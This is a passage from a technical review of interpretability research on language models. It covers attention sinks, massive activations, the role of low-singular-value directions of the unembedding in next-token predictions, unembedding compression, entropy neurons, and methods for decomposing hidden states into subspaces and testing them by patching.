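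The random filter also produced repetitive text, so repetition alone doesn't prove that a sink is missing. When Cancedda moved the filters to later layers, text from the randomly filtered model began to recover at layer 4, but the combined filter still produced nonsense at layer 10 and beyond.

### Familiar and unfamiliar text

An average loss can hide damage that affects only a few tokens. If 1% of tokens depended on a removed feature and the loss on each rose by 5, the average would rise by only 0.05. Prompts of about 33 tokens also give few chances to test whether a model can use information from much earlier in a text.

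Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that tests on familiar data can be misleading. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The second attention layer does this by comparing queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention weights.

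They decomposed the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and kept only the leading singular directions. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had appeared in training, even when the bracket types were different. On new patterns, the original made almost no errors, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four directions explained the attention layer.

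The leading directions seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. These features were often enough to find the right bracket in familiar patterns, but new patterns required finer distinctions.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they reduced one attention head at a time from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified models matched the originals more closely on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for a head that appeared to copy names used earlier in the code. Simplifying this head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in one of the other languages, measured on characters in repeated names that the original had predicted correctly. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so simplification doesn't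 always do more harm on unfamiliar data.

Cancedda's filters avoid one cause of this illusion because their directions come from the model's weights and so can't be tailored to a particular set of texts. But the filters can still remove something that matters only in unusual cases. The programming prompts are a useful second test, but they don't separate easy predictions from hard ones. A better test of the sink-preserving filter would measure the loss separately for repeated names, long-range references and languages that are rare in the training data.

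The bracket and code models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, so their results can't predict how much a filter damages Llama 2.

### Other tokens that attract attention

Some tokens other than the first also receive attention from many positions. Cancedda looked for tokens that received high average attention with little variation, excluding the first token and the earliest layers. In the 13B model, about 3% of token-layer combinations (12,236 of 404,748) met these criteria.

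From about layer 13 onwards, these tokens had a much larger share of their hidden state in the bottom band than tokens in general. Their keys also resembled the first token's keys more closely. Both differences were clearer in the 7B and 70B models. Cancedda concludes that these tokens probably act as extra sinks. This is reasonable, but the evidence is correlational, and the thresholds were set by eye. Removing the bottom band from only these tokens would test the conclusion directly.

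Work on the 7B model supports the idea that different sink tokens share a signal. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, collected every hidden state with a norm above 500 from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. The average angle between pairs of these vectors was 3.1 degrees, across passages, layers and positions. Besides the first token, the first full stop in a text often had such a hidden state. When they removed attention from the model and fed it one token at a time, the newline token and the Chinese full stop also produced vectors with very large norms.

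### A single direction

Wang and colleagues also explain where the long vectors come from. They approximated each layer by a matrix and found its leading left singular vector, which is the output direction the layer can amplify most. In the second layer, this vector was within 6.1 degrees of the long hidden states. Cancedda calls this layer "layer 1" and identifies it as the source of the sink vector in the 7B model. The layer's MLP increased the average length of the first token's vector from 3.49 to 932.25.

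A single input direction triggers the jump. When Wang and colleagues fed the MLP each right singular vector of its approximating matrix, only the leading one produced an output vector with a very large norm. Just before the MLP, any token's vector has a large component in this direction if the token comes first in the text, but usually a much smaller one if it comes second.

Removing this component eliminated the long vectors and made the model generate random text. This confirms that the signal is important, but the lost sink may not have caused all the damage, because the scale of the final outputs also became abnormal.

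Near the end of the network, another layer removes the long vector $x$. If the layer adds $Rx$ to its input, where $R$ is a matrix, the output $x + Rx$ is close to zero only when $Rx \approx -x$. So $x$ should be close to an eigenvector of $R$ with a negative eigenvalue, and Wang and colleagues found such an eigenvector at layer 31.

The long vector lies at the top of the spectrum of the layer that creates it and at the bottom of the unembedding's spectrum, where Cancedda found the sink in the last band. A decomposition of the hidden states after the second layer would put the sink in the first component. Ordinary tokens' vectors had an average length of about 47 at that point, so in a text of 33 tokens the first token's vector would account for over 90% of the total squared length.

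These results narrow the role that Cancedda attributed to the bottom band. In the 7B model, the band contains about 205 directions, but the long vectors lie almost along one line, so the experiments provide little evidence about what the other directions do. Cancedda acknowledges that finer bands might reveal more. Most tokens also have no such vector, and the first token has none before the early MLP writes it or after the last layers erase it. Wu and colleagues found that the logits of frequent tokens depend on both ends of the spectrum, so the band also contains other signals. The evidence therefore better supports a "sink direction" than a "sink band", and only for models that form sinks in this way.

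Wang and colleagues found long vectors in Llama, Qwen, Phi-3, Pythia and GPT-2 models, but not in BERT, whose attention runs in both directions. They also found none at the initial tokens in Mistral, whose attention covers only a limited window. In Llama 2, the direction barely changed during fine-tuning. It was almost perpendicular to the corresponding direction in Llama 3, so each training run from scratch probably settles on its own direction.

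### Does the long vector cause the sink?

In the account so far, the long vector appears before the attention sink forms, and the timing usually fits. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that very large activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that sinks appear after large activations. In its interventions, however, removing the sink completely made the models worse, while weakening it moderately improved them.

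However, a sink can form without a very long vector. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a change to training suppressed the large activations but left the sinks in place.

Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found another exception in Qwen3. They counted a sink as formed once at least half of a layer's heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention, averaged over later positions. The sink formed at layer 3 for ten prompts and at layer 7 for forty, but the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 for all fifty. The activation therefore can't have caused the sinks at layer 3, though it may have contributed to those at layer 7.

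### Hidden states before a sink forms

Yang and Song then asked whether the hidden states change before the attention pattern does. For each prompt and layer, they subtracted the average over tokens from the matrix of hidden states and computed its singular values. They used these to calculate summaries such as the share of variance in the largest component. They compared prompts only within the same model and layer, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by learning the layer where sinks usually form.

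Adding these summaries to measurements of current attention improved predictions of whether a sink would form at the next layer. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, rose from 0.857 to 0.913. In a stricter analysis that ranked prompts separately within each model and layer, the gain was 0.107 for sinks forming within the next two layers and 0.053 within three, with no gain within four.

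The size of the effect is uncertain. On 372 new prompts for Qwen3, the gain for sinks exactly two layers away was 0.102, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.223. Yang and Song therefore treat the spectrum as a sign of a change in the hidden states, not as a reliable warning.

After a layer had computed its attention, they also changed the 32 largest singular values of its hidden states, keeping the singular vectors, the average and the total variance the same. They based the pattern of changes on differences between training prompts, such as between prompts that were close to forming a sink and prompts that were far from it. For comparison, they changed the singular values randomly, moving the hidden states by the same distance.

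The chosen edit weakened later sinks in two of the three models tested and strengthened them in the third. In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, making the spectrum more like that of a prompt about to form a sink weakened the sink. In GPT-OSS, a pattern taken from prompts with strong sinks strengthened the sink on all 30 new prompts, raising the sink score by an average of 0.056. This was just outside the range of −0.055 to 0.055 that contained the middle 95% of effects from random edits.

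This is causal evidence that the distribution of variance among hidden states affects later attention. It doesn't identify a sink direction, because the edit changes many singular values at once and the singular vectors differ between prompts. It also can't confirm Cancedda's result, which concerns the fixed singular vectors of the unembedding. In Llama 3.1, the closest relative of Llama 2 that Yang and Song examined, the sink was already present at the first layer they measured, so there were no earlier hidden states to compare.

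## Changes to the final hidden state

When a filter removes a band partway through a network, later layers can repair some of the damage or make it worse. A change to the final hidden state passes through only the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax. Xu tested such changes within the unembedding's bottom band. They moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. Attention sinks can't explain this, because Xu changed only the last token's hidden state, after all the attention layers had finished.

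### Two measures of a change

Let $h$ be the final hidden state after normalisation. Let $W$ be the unembedding with the normalisation weights multiplied in and the average row subtracted. A change $\delta h$ then moves the logits by $\delta\ell = W\,\delta h$. The logit distance is the squared length of this movement,

$$D = \sum_t (\delta\ell_t)^2.$$

The prediction change $K$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old probabilities $p$ to the new ones $p'$, which is the average of $\log(p_t/p'_t)$ weighted by $p_t$. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Substituting the softmax formula for $p'$ gives

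$$K = \log \sum_t p_t e^{\delta\ell_t} - \sum_t p_t\,\delta\ell_t \;\approx\; \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta\ell) = F.$$

The approximation expands the exponential to second order. The first-order terms cancel, leaving half the variance, with each token weighted by its probability. Xu calls $F$ the Fisher term.

For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, both measures can be written as sums over pairs of tokens:

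$$D = \frac1V \sum_{s<t} (\delta\ell_s - \delta\ell_t)^2, \qquad F = \frac12 \sum_{s<t} p_s p_t\,(\delta\ell_s - \delta\ell_t)^2.$$

Each squared term is the change in the log-odds between two tokens. The logit distance weights every pair equally. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has over a billion pairs, and nearly all of them include an implausible token. The Fisher term weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so only pairs of plausible tokens contribute much.

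Suppose a model assigns "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each after "She poured the milk into the". Raising the logit of "cup" by $\epsilon$ and lowering that of "glass" by $\epsilon$ gives a logit distance of $2\epsilon^2$ and a Fisher term of $\epsilon^2/2$. The same change to two very unlikely tokens gives the same logit distance but a Fisher term close to zero.

Whitening also weights every token equally, so two changes with the same logit distance count as equally large, even if one affects the prediction far more.

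### The consequence spectrum

A step of length $\epsilon$ along the singular vector $v_i$ moves the logits by $\epsilon\sigma_i u_i$, where $u_i$ holds the tokens' scores on that direction. The logit distance is then $\epsilon^2\sigma_i^2$ and the Fisher term is $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\sigma_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(u_i)$, so

$$\frac{F}{D} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(u_i).$$

The singular value cancels out of this ratio. In the four-token model, with cat and dog equally likely and the cities ruled out, the ratio is 0 for the first direction and 1/8 for the second. The vocabulary as a whole varies little along a direction with a small singular value, but the few likely tokens may still differ along it.

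To test a whole band, Xu replaced the hidden state's component in that band with its average $\mu$ over a separate set of texts, so that $\delta h = -P_b(h - \mu)$. The consequence spectrum gives each band's ratio relative to the ratio for random subspaces,

$$C_b = \frac{\sum F_b \,/ \sum D_b}{\sum F_{\text{rand}} \,/ \sum D_{\text{rand}}},$$

where the sums run over texts. A value of 1 means that the band's changes affect the prediction as much, per unit of logit distance, as random changes do. Multiplying all of a band's singular values by the same number leaves $C_b$ unchanged, so small singular values don't automatically produce a high value.

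### Results in ten models

Xu studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web texts of 128 tokens each, using the first 512 to compute the averages and the other 1,024 for testing. Xu compared each band with eight random subspaces, using changes of equal length on every text, and chose many of the comparisons before seeing their results.

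Matching the length matters because final hidden states vary unusually widely within the bottom band. Before rescaling, the band's changes had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of the random changes in eight of the ten models. Cancedda found that removing this band after the final layers raised the loss more than removing a random subspace of equal dimension, but that could have been only because the change was longer.

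Changes in the bottom band produced only 0.09 to 0.29 times the logit distance of random changes of the same length. But they changed the prediction more in every model, 3.5 times as much as random changes in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times as much in Qwen3-1.7B. When Xu skipped subtracting the average row, the ratios ranged from 3.9 to 11.2 across all ten models. Per unit of logit distance, changes in the bottom band had 12 to 38 times the effect of random changes.

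$C_b$ stayed between about 0.5 and 2 across most of the spectrum. It rose steeply over the last few bands and was highest at the bottom of the spectrum in every model. The comparison at equal length also held in 55 of 56 further tests, which used earlier token positions, program code and instruction-tuned models. The exception was Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code.

High-variance directions of the hidden states did not show the same pattern. When Xu used a subspace of the same size along the states' leading principal components, the effect per unit of logit distance was only 0.4 to 2.5 times the random baseline.

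The top band usually matters at least as much overall as the bottom band, so "disproportionately" in the paper's title does not refer to total effect. In each of nine models, replacing the top band's component raised the loss at least as much as replacing the bottom band's (by 0.96 to 1.75, compared with 0.17 to 1.23). The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where replacing the bottom band's component raised the loss by 0.79, compared with 0.60 for the top band's. The top band has a large total effect because it changes the logits a lot.

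The bottom band's upper edge, at 5%, is also arbitrary. In every model, the largest singular value inside the band was within 0.3% of the next one outside it. The results therefore describe a trend towards the end of the spectrum.

### A large effect on a minority of texts

Results varied widely between texts, which the average doesn't show. Per unit of logit distance, changes to the bottom band affected predictions more than random changes did in 83–93% of texts. But they also moved the logits less, so the total prediction change was larger than for random changes in only 47–68% of texts.

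The effect on loss was even more uneven across texts. In a typical text, replacing the band's component did no more harm than a random change of the same length, with a median difference in loss between −0.13 and 0.02. The 10% of texts with the largest differences accounted for 63–115% of the total difference. A figure above 100% means that, across the remaining texts combined, the random change did more harm than replacing the band's component.

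The change also replaced the model's most likely token in 25–48% of texts, compared with 10–29% for random changes. Next-token accuracy fell by 3 to 20 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for random changes.

### The difference between likely tokens

Xu's explanation is that the most likely tokens differ from one another along the bottom band. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the unembedding rows of the two leading candidates, a change $\delta h$ shifts their log-odds by $(w_1 - w_2)\cdot\delta h$. The band's share of their difference is

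$$\frac{\|P_b(w_1 - w_2)\|^2}{\|w_1 - w_2\|^2}.$$

For the leading candidates, the band's share was several times the 5% that a random subspace of the same size would hold on average. For two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the expected share is the band's share of the squared singular values, about 1.6–2.1%. The two candidates were variants of the same word, differing only in capitalisation, a leading space or an inflection, in just 126 of 10,240 cases.

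Likely tokens are usually common ones, so Xu also drew pairs of different tokens in proportion to the average probability the model assigns them. The share for these frequency-matched pairs was 7.2 to 10.8 times that for uniformly drawn pairs, and the share for the leading candidates was 1.29 to 1.59 times that for the frequency-matched pairs. With middle values, the shares would be roughly 2% for uniform pairs, 16% for frequency-matched pairs and 23% for the leading candidates.

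Most of the effect therefore reflects general differences between common tokens, and a smaller part comes from the particular context. One plausible reason is that the decomposition counts every token once. Most tokens in the vocabulary are rare, so a direction that separates common tokens but hardly separates rare ones gets a small singular value. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the logits of frequent tokens depend on both ends of the spectrum.

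The share also predicts which texts have extra loss. Xu sorted texts into ten groups by the band's share of the difference between the leading candidates. The extra loss stayed near or below zero in groups with an average share under 5%, and rose only above that level. Within each model, the share had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.82 with the size of the prediction change relative to random.

The band affects more than the choice between the top two tokens. Xu split the band's excess prediction change into three parts. Between 27% and 51% came from probability moving between the top two tokens, and 44–64% from probability moving between that pair and all other tokens. The remaining 1–15% came from shifts among the other tokens. In eight of the ten models, when the most likely token changed, the runner-up replaced it less often than under random changes.

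### Donor texts and temperature

Xu used patching to test whether the bottom band carries a preference that can transfer between texts. Xu replaced a text's component in the band with the component from a donor text whose most likely token was the original text's second most likely. In nine models, the median replacement closed 15–54% of the gap between the two texts' log-odds, beyond what random replacements of equal length closed. In Qwen3-8B the figure was 13%, with an interval from −1% to 27%.

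Randomly chosen donors gave no such transfer. Their estimates lay between −5% and 3%, and every interval included zero. This is weaker counterevidence than it seems, because a random donor usually gives the first text's candidates almost no probability and so has no meaningful preference between them. But the transfer from matched donors was no larger than geometry alone would predict from the share of the candidates' difference that lies in the band. The experiment therefore confirms that the difference has an effect, but adds no evidence of a specialised mechanism for storing choices.

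Raising the softmax temperature provides another check, because dividing all logits by a temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even and spreads the Fisher term's weight over more pairs. At a temperature of 0.5, the band's prediction change was 3.6 to 10.4 times random. At 8, it was only 0.09 to 0.30 times random, almost the same as the ratio of logit distances. This convergence is mathematically guaranteed at very high temperatures, so the informative result is that the excess persists at moderate ones. In the Pythia models, the extra loss was also largest (0.23 to 2.02) for the third of texts with the most concentrated predictions and smallest (0.01 to 0.33) for the third with the most even ones.

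The theory of next-token training may explain this arrangement. In simplified models, the logit gaps between possible and impossible tokens keep growing. Xu proposes that the distinction between possible and impossible tokens might occupy the top of the spectrum, while the odds among possible tokens might occupy the bottom. The data support only the second half of this proposal. In all ten models, shifts between the two leading candidates made up a larger share of the prediction change, relative to random, in the bottom band than in the top band. But there was no consistent sign that the top band specialises in excluding implausible tokens.

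### Truncating the unembedding

Low-rank compression often discards the directions with the smallest singular values, because this minimizes the total squared error in the matrix. Xu tested this choice by removing 5%, 10% or 20% of the directions from the unembedding and adding a constant to preserve their average contribution. The table shows the results at 20% for three ways of choosing which directions to remove.

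| Rule for choosing directions | Information used | Loss at 20% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest singular values | Unembedding only | 0.11 to 1.24 above random truncation |
| Smallest expected Fisher term | Unembedding, hidden states and predicted probabilities | 0.07 to 0.28 below random truncation |
| Smallest error in the logits on real texts (whitened truncation) | Unembedding and hidden states | Below the Fisher ranking in nine of ten models |

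The singular-value ranking was worse than random at all three levels in every model. The Fisher ranking gave very different directions, with at most 27% overlap at the 20% level.

Whitened truncation did best in most models, although it doesn't use the predicted probabilities. It follows an earlier compression method, SVD-LLM, and accounts for how widely hidden states vary along each direction. At 20%, about half of what it removed (47–63%) still lay in the four bottom bands. Much of the damage from the singular-value ranking therefore seems to come from ignoring the hidden states, which have large components at the bottom of the spectrum. Avoiding that damage doesn't require knowing which tokens are likely. Whitened truncation could also remove any subspace, while the other two rules could remove only singular directions.

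Xu didn't retrain the truncated models, and retraining might recover some of the loss. The wider study is a preprint that covers only one site in models of up to 8 billion parameters, with inputs of at most 128 tokens. Changes of equal length make a fair geometric comparison, but may produce hidden states that the model never reaches on real text. The experiments provide little evidence about the middle layers, where the same directions may affect later computation in other ways.

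### Confidence through the normalisation

The bottom of the spectrum can also affect predictions indirectly. The final normalisation divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, so a component that barely affects the logits directly can still shrink all of them by making the hidden state larger.

For example, suppose a hidden state of length 3 gives "cup" a logit 2 higher than "glass", so "cup" has 88% of their combined probability. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 4, along a direction with a singular value of zero, increases the length to 5. Normalisation then shrinks the original part to three fifths of its previous size. This reduces the gap to 1.2 and the share of "cup" to 77%, but "cup" still ranks first.

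*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons in the last MLP that work this way, called entropy neurons. They have unusually large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of the unembedding drop almost to zero for about the last 12 of 768 directions, and the six entropy neurons studied in the paper write almost entirely into this subspace.

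The indirect route, through the normalisation's scale, was measured by setting one neuron at a time to its average activation and recording the change in loss, first with the scale free to change and then with it held fixed. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, about 80% of the effect of the strongest entropy neurons depended on the scale, compared with 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

One such neuron reduces overconfidence. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a 100-token passage twice in a row, the model became much more certain during the repeat. Limiting this neuron's activation to its average from the first reading reduced the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) by up to a further 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right and reduced it when the model was confidently wrong.

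The size of this nearly unused subspace may depend on training. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had smaller singular values than one trained without it, especially among the last ten or so.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism by removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the variable scale in each normalisation step with a constant. In GPT-2 Medium, setting any of the three strongest entropy neurons to its average value then had no effect on the loss. Fine-tuning with normalisation left in place also weakened these neurons' effect but didn't eliminate it.

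The modified model was more confident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the silent neurons explain only part of this drop, since removing normalisation also changes the inputs to every other component. GPT-2 does regulate its confidence through the scale, but this doesn't seem essential to its performance, since the modified models lost little accuracy overall.

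Xu's main experiment rules out this route by holding the scale fixed. In the 56 further tests, the band's effect on the prediction was only 1.00 to 1.21 times as large when the scale could change. Most of the effect of replacing the whole component is therefore direct. This is compatible with the entropy neuron results, which concern a few neurons and often a much smaller subspace. Entropy neurons also leave the ranking of tokens mostly intact, while Xu's changes often replaced the top token.

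The Qwen3 models show that the bottom band can contain directions of both kinds. In the 8B model, two directions have singular values near zero, and they held 43% of the squared length of the band's changes. In the 1.7B model, three such directions held 38%. These nearly unused directions had been diluting the effect of the others. When Xu left them out, the prediction change at equal length rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times the random baseline in the 8B model and from 4.1 to 8.5 times in the 1.7B model.

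### A "reasoning subspace"

*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) divides the final hidden state into a "semantic subspace", which determines the output, and a "reasoning subspace", which holds intermediate computation that the unembedding discards. In its theory, the reasoning subspace contains only directions with a singular value of exactly zero. Real unembeddings rarely have any, so *HARP* uses the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and treats their effect on the logits as negligible.

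To support this approximation, they removed the subspace in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B on question-answering prompts, and found that the tokens each model had generated kept their top rankings. However, a token can stay in first place while its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, which would raise the loss by about 0.8 if that token were correct. They didn't measure the loss or the full distribution, or compare the results with random removals of equal length.

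Xu repeated the removal on web text in Llama-3.1-8B, using the same version of the unembedding. The original top token stayed first in 47% of texts, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length, and predictions changed 4.3 times as much as after random removals. The different prompts and scoring may explain the disagreement. Xu found the largest extra losses where predictions were most concentrated, which counts against the explanation that short factual answers are harder to overturn because they are more certain.

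Hu and colleagues have better evidence that the subspace contains useful information. They trained a small network to detect false answers from the hidden state's coordinates in the bottom band, and measured how often it rated a randomly chosen false answer as more likely to be false than a true one. Guessing would give 50%. With Qwen, the network scored 84.0% on one set of questions and 88.1% on another, compared with 67.6% and 68.6% for a detector that used randomly selected singular directions. The gap was also large with Llama.

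This doesn't establish that the information is a trace of reasoning. The same directions carry differences between likely tokens and, in some models, signals that regulate confidence, and either could help reveal a doubtful answer. Output confidence alone doesn't match the detector, though. With Qwen, a detector using only the probabilities of the generated tokens scored 83.1% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 30.5% on questions about a supplied passage. The bottom-band detector scored 92.8% and 88.4% on the same two sets. A stricter test would train a detector on the entropy and the gap between the leading candidates at every token, then check how much the bottom band adds.

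## Comparisons with subspaces found by other criteria

Singular vectors are one of many ways to divide a hidden space. Other methods divide it by statistical independence, by the directions an attention head reads, or by the token the model is about to predict. If these criteria isolate a model's working parts much better than variance does, then the parts exist but spectral bands are a poor way to find them.

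### Dividing the space by nearest neighbours

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start from the fact that many features exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "of". A model can store such features in overlapping directions with little confusion, because they never occur together. The previous token and the topic of the text do occur together, so overlap between them would cause errors. Training should therefore give each group of exclusive features its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Each subspace would work like a variable in a program, holding one value at a time.

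Huang and Hahn checked this in a toy model that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The features formed two groups of 20, and each group had one active feature on 75% of inputs and none on the rest. After training, features from different groups were perpendicular, while features in the same group overlapped, and each group took up five dimensions. The separation weakened when each group was active on only 25% of inputs, since features from different groups were then rarely active together.

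To find such subspaces without knowing the features, Huang and Hahn propose neighbour distance minimisation. The method rotates the hidden states with an orthogonal matrix $R$ and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. Let $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ be the part of the $n$-th rotated hidden state in block $s$, and let $n^*$ be its nearest neighbour within that block. Training adjusts $R$ to minimise

$$\frac1N \sum_s \sum_n \left\| \hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)} \right\|.$$

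This can work where variance fails. Suppose, for example, that two independent variables each equal 1 or −1, and a model represents them along perpendicular axes with a little noise. The hidden states form four small round clusters at the corners of a square. The variance is equal in every direction, as in the varimax example, so principal component analysis cannot find the axes. But the points fall into two clusters when projected onto either axis, and three when projected onto a diagonal. With three clusters instead of two, the same number of points covers 1.5 times the length. The average distance to the nearest neighbour is therefore about 1.5 times as large on the diagonal, so minimising it recovers the axes.

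Neighbour distance is a rough measure of a block's entropy, or how unpredictable its contents are. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the entropy of the separate blocks makes them less dependent on one another. Independent component analysis has a similar aim but looks for single axes.

Because the right block sizes are unknown, the algorithm starts training with small blocks of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information of each pair, which is how much one block reveals about the other. If a pair's mutual information is above a threshold that depends on the pair's size, the algorithm merges the two blocks and continues rotating. It stops when no pair exceeds its threshold.

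In the toy model, the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly as two blocks of six dimensions. With 160 or 400 features, the result was close to correct, although the rotation sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed in one block. The method doesn't need to give each of the 40 features its own axis, which would be impossible in 12 dimensions.

### Five patching tests in GPT-2 Small

For a real model, Huang and Hahn relied on circuits, sets of components that earlier researchers had traced for particular tasks. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name and pass on its position and identity. Later heads use this information to copy "Mary" rather than "John".

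Huang and Hahn chose points in the network where a piece of information had arrived but no later head had used it yet. The five tests covered:

- the previous token, after layer 4
- the position of the repeated name, after layer 6
- the same position, after layer 8
- the repeated name itself, after layer 8
- the starting year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", after layer 9

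Each test patched one block at a time, using a prompt that differed in the relevant information, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. If a variable has its own subspace, one block should account for nearly all of the effect.

They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For $S$ blocks with patching effects $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_S$, it is

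$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |\Delta_i - \Delta_j|}{2S\sum_i \Delta_i}.$$

It is 0 when all effects are equal and approaches 1 when a single block among many has the whole effect. With four blocks, effects of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.75, and effects of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give 0.5. After looking at examples, Huang and Hahn chose 0.6 as the threshold for a good partition.

A very large block would score well just by containing most of the space, so Huang and Hahn also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's dimension, and again after dividing it by the block's variance. The table averages each version over the five tests. All the partitions except the one from sparse autoencoders use the block sizes that neighbour distance minimisation found.

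| Partition | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Principal components, largest in the smallest blocks | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Principal components, smallest in the smallest blocks | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
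| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Principal components do better than a random rotation, but the gap is small on raw effects. Some of their lead in the third column arises because they make the variances of the blocks very unequal, so even an evenly spread effect looks concentrated after division by variance. In the second test, one block of principal components had more than 25 times the variance of any other.

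A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Huang and Hahn grouped similar features and took the subspace each group spans. These subspaces matched the learned partition on raw effects but had much smaller effects per dimension, so their large size probably explains much of their success.

The score of 0.71 somewhat overstates the method's performance, because it is the best of 24 settings and Huang and Hahn used the same five tests to choose among them. But even the lowest score, 0.52, was well above those of both partitions by principal components.

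The year test shows that a block's share of the variance can be a poor guide to its function. Patching one block of 64 dimensions, which held under 4% of the variance, lowered the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points. No other block lowered it by more than 5.4 points. Two smaller blocks that together held about 40% of the variance lowered it by about one point each.

### Readable and unreadable blocks

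To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn took one hidden state and searched about 1.2 million others for those that pointed in nearly the same direction within the block. They then read the source texts and looked for what the texts had in common.

The method found eleven blocks in GPT-2 Small after layer 4. Five encoded the last few words in slightly different ways. Four others encoded the previous token, the position in the text, the topic, and whether the current token had appeared before. The repetition block didn't have a fixed meaning, since it encoded the current token when that token had not appeared before. The other two blocks had no clear interpretation, and neither did four of the thirteen blocks after layer 9. All six unclear blocks had 32 dimensions, the smallest size the method allowed.

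A block can be important even when it is unclear what it represents. In one such block after layer 4, nearly all hidden states pointed in the same direction and differed mainly in length. A similar block after layer 8 had by far the largest effect in the test of the repeated name's position.

Larger models had no detailed circuits to test against, so Huang and Hahn created conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt. One prompt includes the false claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later requires the model to give the field again. The model can answer "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the text. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name rules out answering from memory, and replacing only the first mention disrupts copying.

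Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the answer in the text about 60% of the time. Patching one block of 256 dimensions with values from the first kind of altered prompt raised this to 100%, but patching it with values from the second kind did not change how often the model answered from memory. A block of 64 dimensions affected only copying from the text. Gemma-2-2B also had blocks that mainly affected either copying from the text or answering from memory. When the blocks came from principal components or random rotations, those that affected one tended to affect the other too.

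This is good evidence that the two routes use partly separate subspaces, but it doesn't show that the first block stores facts. As Huang and Hahn point out, the block might contain something that merely helps to retrieve them, such as the person's identity.

### Patches that open a new pathway

All these tests depend on patching, which can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can produce the expected change in output by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

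Their smallest example is a linear network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose we patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, a direction that doesn't involve the third unit. If the original input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Copying the source's component along $v$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch works exactly as if $v$ stored the input, but it does so by using variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one.

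Makelov and colleagues found a likely case in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that write the repeated name's position and the heads that read it, but earlier work found that it contributes little. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has a chosen effect on the output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit gap between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

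| What the patch replaces | MLP activations | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
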